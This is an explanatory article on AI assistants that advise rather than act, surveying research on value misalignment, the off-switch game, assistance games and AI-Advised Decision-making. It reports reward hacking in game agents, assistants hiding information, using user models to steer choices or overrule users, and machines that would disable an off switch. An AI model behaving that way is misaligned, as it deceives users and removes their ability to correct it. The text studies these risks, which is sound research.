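# AI assistants that advise instead of acting: a way to limit the harm of misaligned values

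## What an advising assistant is and what it is meant to prevent

An advising assistant, or adviser, is an AI system that recommends actions to a person, called the user, who decides whether to carry them out. In automation, by contrast, the assistant changes the world directly, without the user's approval of each action. Researchers in AI safety study advisers because an assistant rarely knows exactly what the user wants. If it acts on a mistaken idea of what the user wants, it does the wrong thing, but if it only recommends the action, the user has a chance to refuse.

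### A trip booked and a trip suggested

Take a traveller with one day in a harbour city. She has filled the morning and has four hours left. The art gallery would take all four; the harbour museum and the lighthouse take two hours each. If anyone could get the numbers out of her, she would put the gallery at 4 points and the other two at 3 points each. Her assistant watched her pick a sculpture park that morning and overestimates how much she likes art, so its figure for the gallery is 8. About the museum and the lighthouse it happens to be right. (The setting is a cut-down version of a test problem from De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*; the numbers are only for illustration.)

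If the assistant does the booking, it buys the gallery ticket because it values the gallery at 8 and the two alternatives at 3 each. She then spends an afternoon worth 4 to her when she could have had one worth 6. If the assistant can only suggest, it sends a message asking whether she has considered the gallery. She decides she would rather see two things than one, and loses a few seconds to the assistant's mistake.

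Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions made one after another. Here, each state is the list of sights in the plan so far, and each action adds or removes a sight. An MDP also includes the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. These probabilities are trivial here, because adding the gallery always produces a plan with the gallery in it, but they would matter to a shopkeeper who orders stock without knowing tomorrow's demand. Finally, an MDP has a reward function, which scores outcomes. De Peuter and Kaski score each step by how much it improves the trip, so that the scores add up to the value of the finished plan.

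A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or how likely each action is. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected from taking it now. For the traveller, the gallery has a higher immediate reward than the harbour museum (4 against 3), but the museum has a higher Q-value (6 against 4) because it leaves time for the lighthouse.

That difference matters a good deal for the hope that advice will limit harm. A traveller who compares whole afternoons can see what is wrong with the advice and turns the gallery down. A traveller who compares one sight with another accepts the same bad advice, because she rates the gallery 4 and the other sight 3, and she ends up exactly where the booking assistant would have put her.

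The power to refuse advice can also hurt the traveller. Suppose the assistant has her tastes right and suggests the harbour museum. The traveller who compares sight by sight refuses, goes to the gallery, and gets 2 points fewer than she would have with automation. De Peuter and Kaski point to work by Elmalech and colleagues in which people who misunderstood a problem rejected advice that was in their interest. Whether the power to refuse helps overall depends on who is wrong more often, and about what.

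### Where the wrong goal comes from

The traveller doesn't write down her reward function before the assistant starts, mostly because people can't. De Peuter and Kaski give the example of an architect, for whom every house is a new problem with new clients. The architect knows how to design houses and has a goal for this one, but the goal is tacit and complex, and nobody can write it as a formula.

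Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, list several reasons why a reward function fixed in advance is unlikely to match what its designer wants. Designers do not fully know their own preferences, and limited time, limited computing power and bugs prevent them from programming all the preferences they do know. The reward function relies on the system's observations, which may not accurately reflect the state of the world. The system's actions may also affect its sensors or its reward in ways the designer never intended.

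When a system searches hard for high scores, a measure that tracks the goal well enough in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it. This effect is called Goodhart's law. Everitt and Hutter collect real cases. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a trained agent got more points by going round in a small circle and hitting the same targets, crashing into other boats as it went, than it could by winning the race. In another game, Road Runner, an agent learned to get killed at the end of the first level, which let it avoid the harder second one.

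An assistant can instead infer the reward function from what the user does. The traveller's assistant did this based on one sculpture park. More observations help, but they may not explain her choices. If she never picks a sight far from her route, she may dislike walking or may never have thought to look further away, and her choices would look the same in both cases. De Peuter and Kaski cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing a person is not always enough to separate their biases from their rewards.

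Value misalignment is the difference between what the assistant pursues and what the user wants, and Everitt and Hutter put a number on it. Write *u* for the user's true utility function, which scores whole courses of events, and *v* for the utility function that the system pursues. Then

misalignment = E[ |*u* − *v*| ],

the expected absolute difference between the two scores. The expectation runs over the courses of events that the system's actual behaviour brings about. Two technical steps go with this. The system knows the world only through its observations, so Everitt and Hutter replace *u* by its expected value given what the system has done and observed. They also rescale both functions to have mean 0 and mean square 1, so that the choice of units makes no difference.

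They then prove a simple bound:

value to the user ≥ value by the system's own measure − misalignment.

The day trip example fits the bound if we skip the rescaling. Booking the gallery scores 8 on the assistant's own measure, the two functions differ by 4, and the traveller gets 4. The bound is only a minimum, so a system can do better. Everitt and Hutter say that most AI systems of their day had reward functions that would serve people badly under extreme optimisation, but were useful anyway because they weren't capable enough to optimise them very far. For highly intelligent systems, they expected value to the user to fall rapidly as misalignment grows.

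Now put advice into the same sum. The traveller refuses the gallery and sees the museum and the lighthouse, and on that afternoon the two functions agree: both give 6. Measured misalignment is zero. Yet the assistant's figure for the gallery is as wrong as it was before. What the refusal did was keep the error out of the events that actually happen, and it does so only for as long as she goes on refusing. (A refusal is also evidence about her tastes, and AI-Advised Decision-making, the method that De Peuter and Kaski propose, has the assistant learn from it.)

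Everitt and Hutter replaced the 2018 report with a new one in 2019. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the new report, has a narrower subject: how to design systems that gain nothing by interfering with the process that produces their reward. It leaves open how to specify a good reward function, so the older definition is still more useful for a plain mistake about someone's tastes.

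De Peuter and Kaski cite the 2018 report in their ethics statement, where they call assistance through advice "a promising solution for the value alignment problem". The report supports their description of the problem, but Everitt and Hutter don't discuss advice as a solution. In the approach they describe, a human supplies data from which the system learns its reward function, while the system continues to act by itself. The closest they come to advice is a brief mention of Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents, which would choose whatever action a person would approve of after thinking about it for a long time. Most likely no person would actually do that thinking, so nobody would have a chance to refuse the action. The argument for advice therefore has to come from De Peuter and Kaski themselves and from the tests that they and others have run.

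### From answering questions to acting alone

Assistants vary in how much they do themselves, and advice is one point on that range. An assistant can answer a traveller's questions, such as how long the harbour museum takes. It can recommend an action. It can prepare a booking and wait for her to confirm it. Or it can make the booking without waiting, which is automation. One way to distinguish automation from the rest is to ask what happens if the traveller does nothing. Only automation books her afternoon in that case.

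Some designs are harder to classify as advising or acting. In shared autonomy, the user gives commands, but the system infers a goal from them and pursues that goal, even if this means not following the commands. De Peuter and Kaski count this as automation, even though the user gives commands throughout. Dimitrakakis and colleagues studied a system that acts by itself but that the user can override at a cost, so a user who does nothing is in effect consenting to its actions.

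An assistant's place on this range also affects how much risk it should take. De Peuter and Kaski note that an automating assistant that is uncertain about the reward function has to be more risk-averse than an adviser, because it cannot count on the user to stop a bad decision. An adviser can suggest an option that is unlikely to succeed, since the user can reject it.

Proposals to limit AI systems mostly to answering questions are older than today's assistants. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed "oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They were concerned with systems far more intelligent than people, and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow role. Answers also affect the world. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, relays a worry of Bostrom's that an oracle's responses might manipulate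 users into asking it easy, useless questions.

Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute hoped to work out a theory of safe goals for very powerful AI, but Karnofsky thought this hopeless as a main line of defence. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the safety argument, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback loops. In his terms, an agent calculates which action would maximise some parameter and then executes it, whereas a tool makes the same calculation but displays the result in a form the user can understand, along with the likely consequences and other good options. His example was Google Maps, which shows a route that the driver is free to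 ignore. He argued that such a program has no overarching want and therefore no reason to trick anyone.

An advising assistant of De Peuter and Kaski's kind looks like one of Karnofsky's tools from the outside but works differently inside. Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, scores routes, whereas the assistant scores pieces of advice by the reward it expects the user to collect after hearing them. To do this, it needs a user model, a mathematical prediction of how the user will choose with and without the advice. In De Peuter and Kaski's formal definition, the assistant's actions *are* the advice, so it does execute something, and Karnofsky's assurance about trickery does not apply to it. Suppose the user model predicts that the traveller will accept the gallery if it comes after two dull suggestions. The assistant still rates the gallery at 8, but its best plan may now be to open with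 two dull suggestions. De Peuter and Kaski warn in general terms that an assistant with a highly accurate user model might find ways to weaken the user's control, for instance by exploiting biases.

The "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 moves back towards the oracle. It would form theories that explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own in the world. One use they propose is checking other AI systems by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm.

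The standard objection to all of these is that advisers will not stay advisers. Gwern argues this at length, partly on economic grounds. People want results more than they want excellent advice on how to get them. Human review is also slow. If it takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can at most double the speed. Gwern's real-world example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, wins came increasingly from human errors, including misclicks.

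The other part of the case is that agents are more capable. A system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more from them. An agent can also turn itself into a tool by taking no action, so it should never do worse than a tool. This last argument is weaker than it seems, at least for the traveller, because it measures performance by the system's own objective. The booking assistant did beat the adviser by that measure, because it got her into the gallery.

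The economic pressure is harder to answer. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to persist. The problem can also arise without anyone redesigning the assistant. Gwern argues that the more users trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A traveller who has had twenty good suggestions may well accept the twenty-first without reading it, and it is then unclear what harm she avoids by having an assistant that only advises.

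### Refusing bad advice and staying in control

De Peuter and Kaski see two basic advantages in an assistant that advises. First, the user can consider advice with little effort and quickly reject it when it is bad. Second, the user stays firmly in control. These advantages are easy to confuse because De Peuter and Kaski describe control partly as the ability to reject harmful advice, and in the simplest version of the day trip example the two look the same.

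To refuse a bad suggestion, a user has to notice that it is bad. De Peuter and Kaski grant that the safety of advice depends on this, and that particular biases may lead a user to follow bad advice. An experimenter can measure refusal fairly directly, by giving people individual bad suggestions and counting how many they take. It is harder to test control, meaning who settles the outcome. The experimenter has to ask whether the afternoon would have gone differently if the traveller had wanted something else, and whether it would have if the assistant had been pursuing a different goal.

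De Peuter and Kaski give another reason to think that control is safe: an advising assistant has to convince the user, which forces it to be understandable. That may be true, but in their experiments the assistant recommends actions without giving reasons. An assistant can convince someone without explaining anything, and a good user model helps it do so.

The traveller who compares sight by sight has the final say on every booking, but she still takes bad advice and goes to the gallery. A traveller with the opposite problem has sharp judgement but has done no research. She refuses any suggestion that is worse than her own next idea, but for the afternoon she has only thought of two cafés, worth 1 point each. The assistant suggests a wax museum for the first two hours and a toy museum for the rest, worth 2 points each, and never mentions the harbour museum or the lighthouse. She accepts both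 suggestions, which is the right choice given what she knows. Her judgement protects her from advice that would leave her worse off, but the assistant still decides how she spends her time, and an experiment that only counted refusals would not detect this.

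## The off-switch game: what a person's power to refuse is worth

The traveller who turned down the gallery had an afternoon worth 6 points instead of the 4 she would have got from the booking assistant, so the power to refuse was worth 2 points to her that day. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model for calculating the value of this power before anyone knows whether the suggestion is good. It also shows when even an assistant that faithfully serves the user will do better by acting without giving her the chance to refuse.

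### A goal that only the user knows

The off-switch game is an assistance game, a type of model in which a user and an assistant act in the same world and collect the same reward, but only the user knows the reward function. The assistant starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, and revises that belief as it observes what she does.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described the assistant's problem as an MDP in which the assistant sees the user's actions but not her goal. Fern and colleagues had reported in 2007 that, in tests with people, such an assistant substantially reduced the user's effort in two game-like tasks and in finding folders on a computer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, made the user a second player with her own policy.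 At each step she chooses an action *a*, the assistant chooses an action *b*, and both receive the reward R(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ), where *s* is the current state and θ represents her tastes. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward.

The user and the assistant share a reward, so the user gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, without anyone programming either as a goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the assistant should learn from an action depends on the user's whole policy. For example, a visit to the harbour museum is good evidence that the traveller likes ships if she chose it over closer museums, but poor evidence if she always goes to the nearest one. In 2020, Shah and colleagues argued that assistance games are a better basis for assistants than learning a reward function first and then optimising it. An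 assistant that learns and acts under a single policy has a reason to ask questions when the answers would change what it does.

One early version comes very close to advice. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), Fern and Tadepalli assumed that the user accepts the assistant's action when it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise. An assistant that looks only one step ahead then does nearly as well as one that knows the goal from the start. They proved that the shortfall is at most the entropy of the assistant's initial belief, a measure of uncertainty that is 3 bits for eight equally likely goals and only 10 bits for 1,024. Wrong guesses therefore do little harm as long as the user can recognise them and loses nothing by ignoring them.

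### Acting, doing nothing or proposing

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced the assistance game to a single decision. They wanted to know when a machine that serves a person would leave its off switch alone. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

The assistant is considering one action, worth *U* to the user. *U* may be negative, and the assistant has only a belief about its value. The assistant can act at once, bypassing the user; do nothing, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

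Acting is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* under the assistant's belief. If the user is rational and knows what the action is worth to her, she lets it go ahead when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. She therefore gets *U* or 0, whichever is larger, and proposing is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, its average can't be less than the average of either:

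E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

So proposing is always at least as good as either of the other two options. It is strictly better than both whenever the assistant gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the action instead, the user accepts it when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her power to refuse adds 4 points to the best the assistant could do alone, which is the expected loss she blocks. The original game assumes that interrupting the user does no harm, but if it did more than 4 points of harm, the assistant should act without asking.

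The advantage of proposing shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.99 that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and proposing 9.9. At certainty both are worth 10, because the assistant has nothing left to learn from the user's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a standard theorem that a decision-maker never loses on average by getting free information before choosing. The user's answer provides such information only if it depends on *U*. If lightning hit the off switch at random, waiting for it would never be worth more than the better of acting and doing nothing.

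### Users who make mistakes

Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so proposing is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Acting is still worth 2, so it is better than proposing once *e* exceeds 0.4. The threshold is this high only because the assistant is so unsure. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, and the action is more likely good than bad, proposing is better only if the user errs less often than the assistant would by acting. If the assistant is 99% sure the action is good, a user who errs more than 1% of the time is a worse judge by its figures, and it should act without her.

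The weakness is that the assistant relies on its own estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose the probability that the user wants the action is 0.6, but the assistant has misread her tastes and puts it at 0.99. She misjudges one proposal in ten. The assistant calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and proposing 8.9, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and proposing 5. Misreading her tastes has also led the assistant to act without consulting her, when she could have corrected the error.

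An adviser of De Peuter and Kaski's kind can't go wrong in this way, because it can only give advice. It sends the proposal even when it is 99% sure. If its confidence is justified, the user gets 8.9 points instead of 9.8. Relying on the off-switch argument alone works only if the assistant's uncertainty is about right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more detailed model of human error, in which the user lets the action go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)). A larger β means a less reliable user. With β = 5, she gets about 12% of decisions wrong when 10 points are at stake and 45% when only 1 point is. The model makes the generous assumption that people err less when more is at stake, and experiments would be needed to find out how often they really misjudge advice. As an example of a very unreliable user, the researchers imagine a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving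 car. The car can judge fairly well what it should do and the toddler can't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

When the belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

gain from proposing = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *r* is how steeply, on average, the user's chance of accepting rises with *U*, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is the value her judgement adds, and the second is the value her overruling would lose if it were unrelated to *U*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, drops the bell curve and the error formula as unrealistic. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

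Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an assistant is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. If designers make it more uncertain than that to secure the off switch, it becomes more willing to defer but less able to pick a good action to propose. This loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied imperfect users further. In their model, the user orders an action in each round, and the assistant either carries it out or does something else. It learns her tastes from her orders. They proved that an ideal assistant with a correct model of the user never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. The less reliable she is, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her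 orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

That is a real argument against giving the user the last word. Milli and colleagues then tested what happens when the assistant's model of the user is wrong. In their simulations, the assistant scored actions by a list of features and had to learn how much the user cared about each. When the list left out features she cared about, the assistant obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than if it had always followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The assistant became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

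Milli and colleagues write that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret," and this could happen to the traveller too. Suppose she has a bad knee, the lighthouse has 200 steps, and the assistant's list has no entry for stairs. When she avoids a lighthouse that fits all her known tastes, the assistant assumes she made a mistake and overrules her.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy. The assistant obeys the first ten orders whatever it calculates. For each one, it estimates the tastes that would best explain that order alone, then checks whether an assistant with that estimate would choose the action the user ordered. An assistant with an adequate list of features should almost always pass this test. If it often fails, something is probably missing from the list, and the assistant should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped assistants that lacked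 features and didn't hurt those that had them all. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. In the meantime, an adviser can capture part of the gain by telling the traveller that she would probably enjoy the lighthouse, which gives her a chance to mention her knee.

### When the assistant knows something the user doesn't

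The off-switch game assumes that a rational user knows exactly what the proposed action is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that an assistant with the right goal, serving a perfectly rational user, may still do best by sometimes not asking.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

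| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing from the question. On version 1.0, saying yes would earn −1 on average, so she refuses and earns 0. On version 2.0, saying yes would earn +2 on average, so she accepts. The average over both versions is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-version code at once and asks only about new-version code. The user then knows that a question means the code is new-version, and she refuses only when it would crash her computer. This earns 7/4 on average, and no other pair of policies does as well.

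The assistant can fix this by telling the user which code it has. The user then runs the code only when it fits, which raises the average in the same table to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, compared with 1 when the assistant only asks "shall I run this?" Garber and colleagues prove in general that always asking is optimal again if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. More generally, whichever of the two knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision. The value of a user's power to refuse an adviser's proposal therefore depends on the information that comes with it.

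Partial remedies are less dependable. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues gave the user more exact knowledge of her own version. The best payoff rose from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now asked in only one of the two cases where it had asked before. Because the user knew more, the assistant could usefully tell her something about the code by asking. They also found cases in which the assistant asked less often when it knew less, or when it could send a few more messages but not enough to report everything.

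Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function in such a model may not capture everything the user cares about. An assistant that skips the question may therefore give up something she values, even though she gets the highest possible payoff. Their model assumes a single round in which asking doesn't lower the payoff, and they leave open how often cases like these arise outside constructed examples.

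### Choosing what the user gets to see

An assistant that leaves the decision to the user can still influence it through what it shows her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found three reasons why even an assistant that shares the user's goal exactly might hide information.

The first is to pass on something the assistant knows. A user asks her computer for a list of available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Some won't work with her other programs. The assistant knows which, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the ones that won't work, and the user can then pick any version she sees. If the assistant could tell her which versions won't work, it wouldn't need to hide them, though Emmons and colleagues note that explanations take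 time and people may misunderstand them.

The second reason is to learn what the user wants, and here the method looks more like a trick. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine so that her choice will reveal a preference it needs to know for later decisions. The assistant no longer has this reason if she can tell it her preferences.

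The third is to prevent mistakes. The user must pick one of two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. The user in this model errs more often when the options are close in value, so with the manual she often slips when the difference is 1. With the summary, she always sees an expected difference of 4 and rarely slips. At the error rate that Emmons and colleagues use, she averages about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. This small gain is enough to make hiding the manual the optimal choice.

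They also simulated a shopping problem with five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The user could see the first, and the assistant could see the second for some products. The assistant could also hide products from the user. When it had no private information, hiding only did harm, and the more it knew, the more products it was best to hide. With a user who chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her.

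An adviser that draws up a shortlist does much the same thing. The user can still refuse, but she can only judge the options she sees. The traveller, for example, could refuse the wax museum, but her assistant never mentioned the lighthouse. Emmons and colleagues point out that a user who knows the assistant's policy can allow for what it hides. If she knows that her list contains only compatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. They suggest that assistants disclose when they filter information and let the user turn the filter off. In all their examples the assistant has the right goal, which is the most favourable case. An assistant with a wrong idea of the user's tastes could use the same filter to remove the options that would have led her to refuse.

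### AssistanceZero: an assistant that builds without asking

For years, researchers studied only small assistance games because larger ones were too hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best actions is computationally very hard even when every action has a predictable result. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, which allowed larger problems. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning methods for games that the same pair plays repeatedly.

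*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest practical test. An assistant helps a person build a house in the block-building game Minecraft, but only the person can see the blueprint. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Both players move around a small grid, placing and breaking blocks. They share a reward of +1 for each correct action and −1 for each incorrect one, whichever player takes it.

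A standard trial-and-error learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues separated guessing the goal from deciding what to do. Their method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to try out moves before choosing one.

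The assistant also needed a simulated partner to train with. Models based on a nearly perfect builder predicted real people badly, while those that only imitated recordings of people predicted them well but built too slowly. The final model combined imitation with planning, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. With this partner, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's block actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy a human helper, which resembles an early stage in training chatbots, built about 3% and saved the partner four actions.

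Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. On average, they rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often broke the other wrong ones itself.

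Those corrections are most of the control the user keeps. She doesn't approve blocks before they go up, and if she stands still, the assistant keeps building. This is automation, though the user works alongside the assistant and can undo what it does. Undoing a block takes one action, so she can easily fix a wrong guess, and the assistant learns from the correction. If it wrongly bought her a non-refundable gallery ticket, she couldn't get the money back.

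The shared reward also gives her some protection, because her correct blocks count as much as the assistant's own. While trying to rescue the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

None of the four conditions had an assistant that proposed blocks and waited for approval, so the experiment can't show how much of the saving an adviser would have kept. Approving blocks one at a time would probably save very little, since approving a block takes about as much effort as placing it. An adviser would have to propose something larger, such as a whole wall or roof, and the user would have to check it against the blueprint before approving it.

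## How AI-Advised Decision-making chooses its advice

An assistant that proposes a whole wall needs some idea of how the user will reply. AI-Advised Decision-making, which De Peuter and Kaski published in its final form in 2023, centres on predicting that reply. The assistant uses the prediction to choose its advice and, after the user acts, to work out what she wants.

### An assistant for designers

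The method grew out of a proposal for design software. *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski, 2021) describes how, in most design tools, the designer states a goal and the computer then optimises for it without the designer's help. But a goal can be hard to state in advance. Someone planning a day of sightseeing, for example, usually finds out how many museums are too many only by trying. A program can ask questions instead, but it may need hundreds of them to pin down a complex goal.

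Online shops avoid the problem because they have data from millions of customers. Engineers design too few pedestrian suspension bridges to provide enough data to train a recommendation system. De Peuter told Aalto University that in this research a user model based on cognitive science "takes the place of big data". If the assistant already has a rough model of how people turn goals into choices, it may be able to infer a person's goal from a handful of choices.

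In the 2021 proposal, the assistant would show each recommended change to a trip on a map, with the trip's new length and cost, so that the designer didn't have to guess at the consequences. The 2023 experiments use recommendations without these previews. De Peuter and colleagues also stressed in 2021 that designers' goals change as they work, whereas the 2023 method gives each user one reward function that stays fixed for the whole task. A fixed goal is much easier to infer, but it suits a traveller with settled tastes better than an architect who is still discovering what the client likes.

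### One round of advice

De Peuter and Kaski call their problem zero-shot assistance because the assistant starts with no specific information about the user's goals or biases. It has a description of the task, which covers the possible states, the possible actions and what each action leads to, but it lacks two sets of numbers. The first, ω, determines the user's reward function. For the day trip, ω records which of 20 topics the traveller is interested in and how much she is willing to spend on tickets. The second, θ, describes her biases, which here include anything that makes her choose worse than she could, such as limited foresight, missing knowledge or a mistaken picture of the problem. For some travellers, θ includes a refusal to consider any sight more than 500 metres from the current route.

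The assistant holds a joint belief about ω and θ. It recommends an action *a′* for the current trip *s*, such as adding the harbour museum. The traveller then takes an action *a*, which may or may not be the one recommended, and the trip changes from *s* to *s′*. The assistant sees what she did, revises its belief and makes a recommendation for the new trip.

For a user with given ω and θ, the probability that a recommendation leads to a particular new trip is

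P(*s′* | *s*, *a′*) = Σ π̂(*a* | *s*, *a′*; θ, ω) × T(*s′* | *s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all the actions *a* she could take. The first factor, π̂, is the user model: the probability that she takes action *a* after hearing advice *a′*. The second factor, T, is the probability that this action turns *s* into *s′*. The advice appears only in the first factor. The assistant can therefore make the traveller more or less likely to add the museum, but the trip changes only through something she does. With automation, the user model drops out and the formula shrinks to T(*s′* | *s*, *a′*). If she would accept the museum 70% of the time, recommending it puts it in the plan with probability 0.7, and automating puts it there with certainty.

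Each possible user defines a different MDP, and the assistant has to advise without knowing which one it is in, because it doesn't know the user's reward function. Earlier assistance methods, such as those of Fern and colleagues, took the user's biases as given.

After each of her actions, the assistant applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in (ω, θ) ∝ old belief in (ω, θ) × π̂(*a* | *s*, *a′*; θ, ω).

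The assistant raises the probability of a possible user if that user would have been likely to do what the real user just did. It can't track every possible user. With twenty topics, each of which may or may not interest the user, there are already 1,048,576 combinations. The day-trip assistant keeps 1,024 guesses, which it reweights but never replaces. The true user is almost never among them, as De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge, so even in their simulations the assistant almost always works with a list of goals that leaves out the right one.

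### How the user model predicts a choice

De Peuter and Kaski assume that people settle for the assistant's suggestion only if they can't think of something better. In the first stage of their user model, the user picks an action without help. The probability that she picks *a* is

*p*₁(*a*) = exp(β₁ Q̂(*a*)) / Σ exp(β₁ Q̂(*b*)),

with the sum over all actions *b*. This is the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones. (The full version also has a factor for actions that she favours from the outset.) The temperature β₁ measures how reliably she chooses. At 0 she picks at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always picking the best. This is the reverse of the β in the off-switch game, where a larger value meant a less reliable user.

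In the second stage, she compares her own pick *a* with the recommendation *a′* and switches with probability

*p*(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ [Q̂(*a′*) − Q̂(*a*)])).

If the two options look equally good to the user, she switches half the time. For the day trip, De Peuter and Kaski set β₂ to ten times β₁, because comparing two options is easier than finding a good one among a hundred. Design problems have a third stage, already present in the 2021 proposal, in which the user can drop her choice and leave the design as it is.

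The hat on Q̂ means that these are the Q-values as the user sees them, and her picture of the task may be wrong or simplified. Q̂ captures most of the biases. A traveller who ignores distant sights, for example, has a picture of the city in which those sights can't be added. The simulated travellers also use a visual rule of thumb to guess how a new stop will change their route, and they look only a few steps ahead. The sight-by-sight traveller from the first example could be modelled this way too, with a Q̂ that counts only the next sight.

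### What one piece of advice is worth

Suppose three actions are worth 0.10, 0.05 and 0 to the user, and she sees these values correctly. The values are invented, but the temperatures, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 20, are in the range that De Peuter and Kaski use for the day trip, where a whole trip scores roughly between 0 and 1 and a single sight adds only a little.

Without advice, the three actions get weights of exp(0.2) = 1.22, exp(0.1) = 1.11 and exp(0) = 1. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%, so she hardly does better than picking at random, and her expected reward is 0.053. Now the assistant recommends the best action. If she had picked the middle one, she switches with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 73%, and if she had picked the worst, with probability 88%. She ends up with the best action 87% of the time. The other cases follow in the same way (percentages are rounded):

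| | Takes best | Takes middle | Takes worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 37% | 33% | 30% | 0.053 |
| Best action advised | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.092 |
| Middle action advised | 27% | 65% | 8% | 0.059 |
| Worst action advised | 32% | 24% | 43% | 0.044 |
| Best action automated | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.100 |
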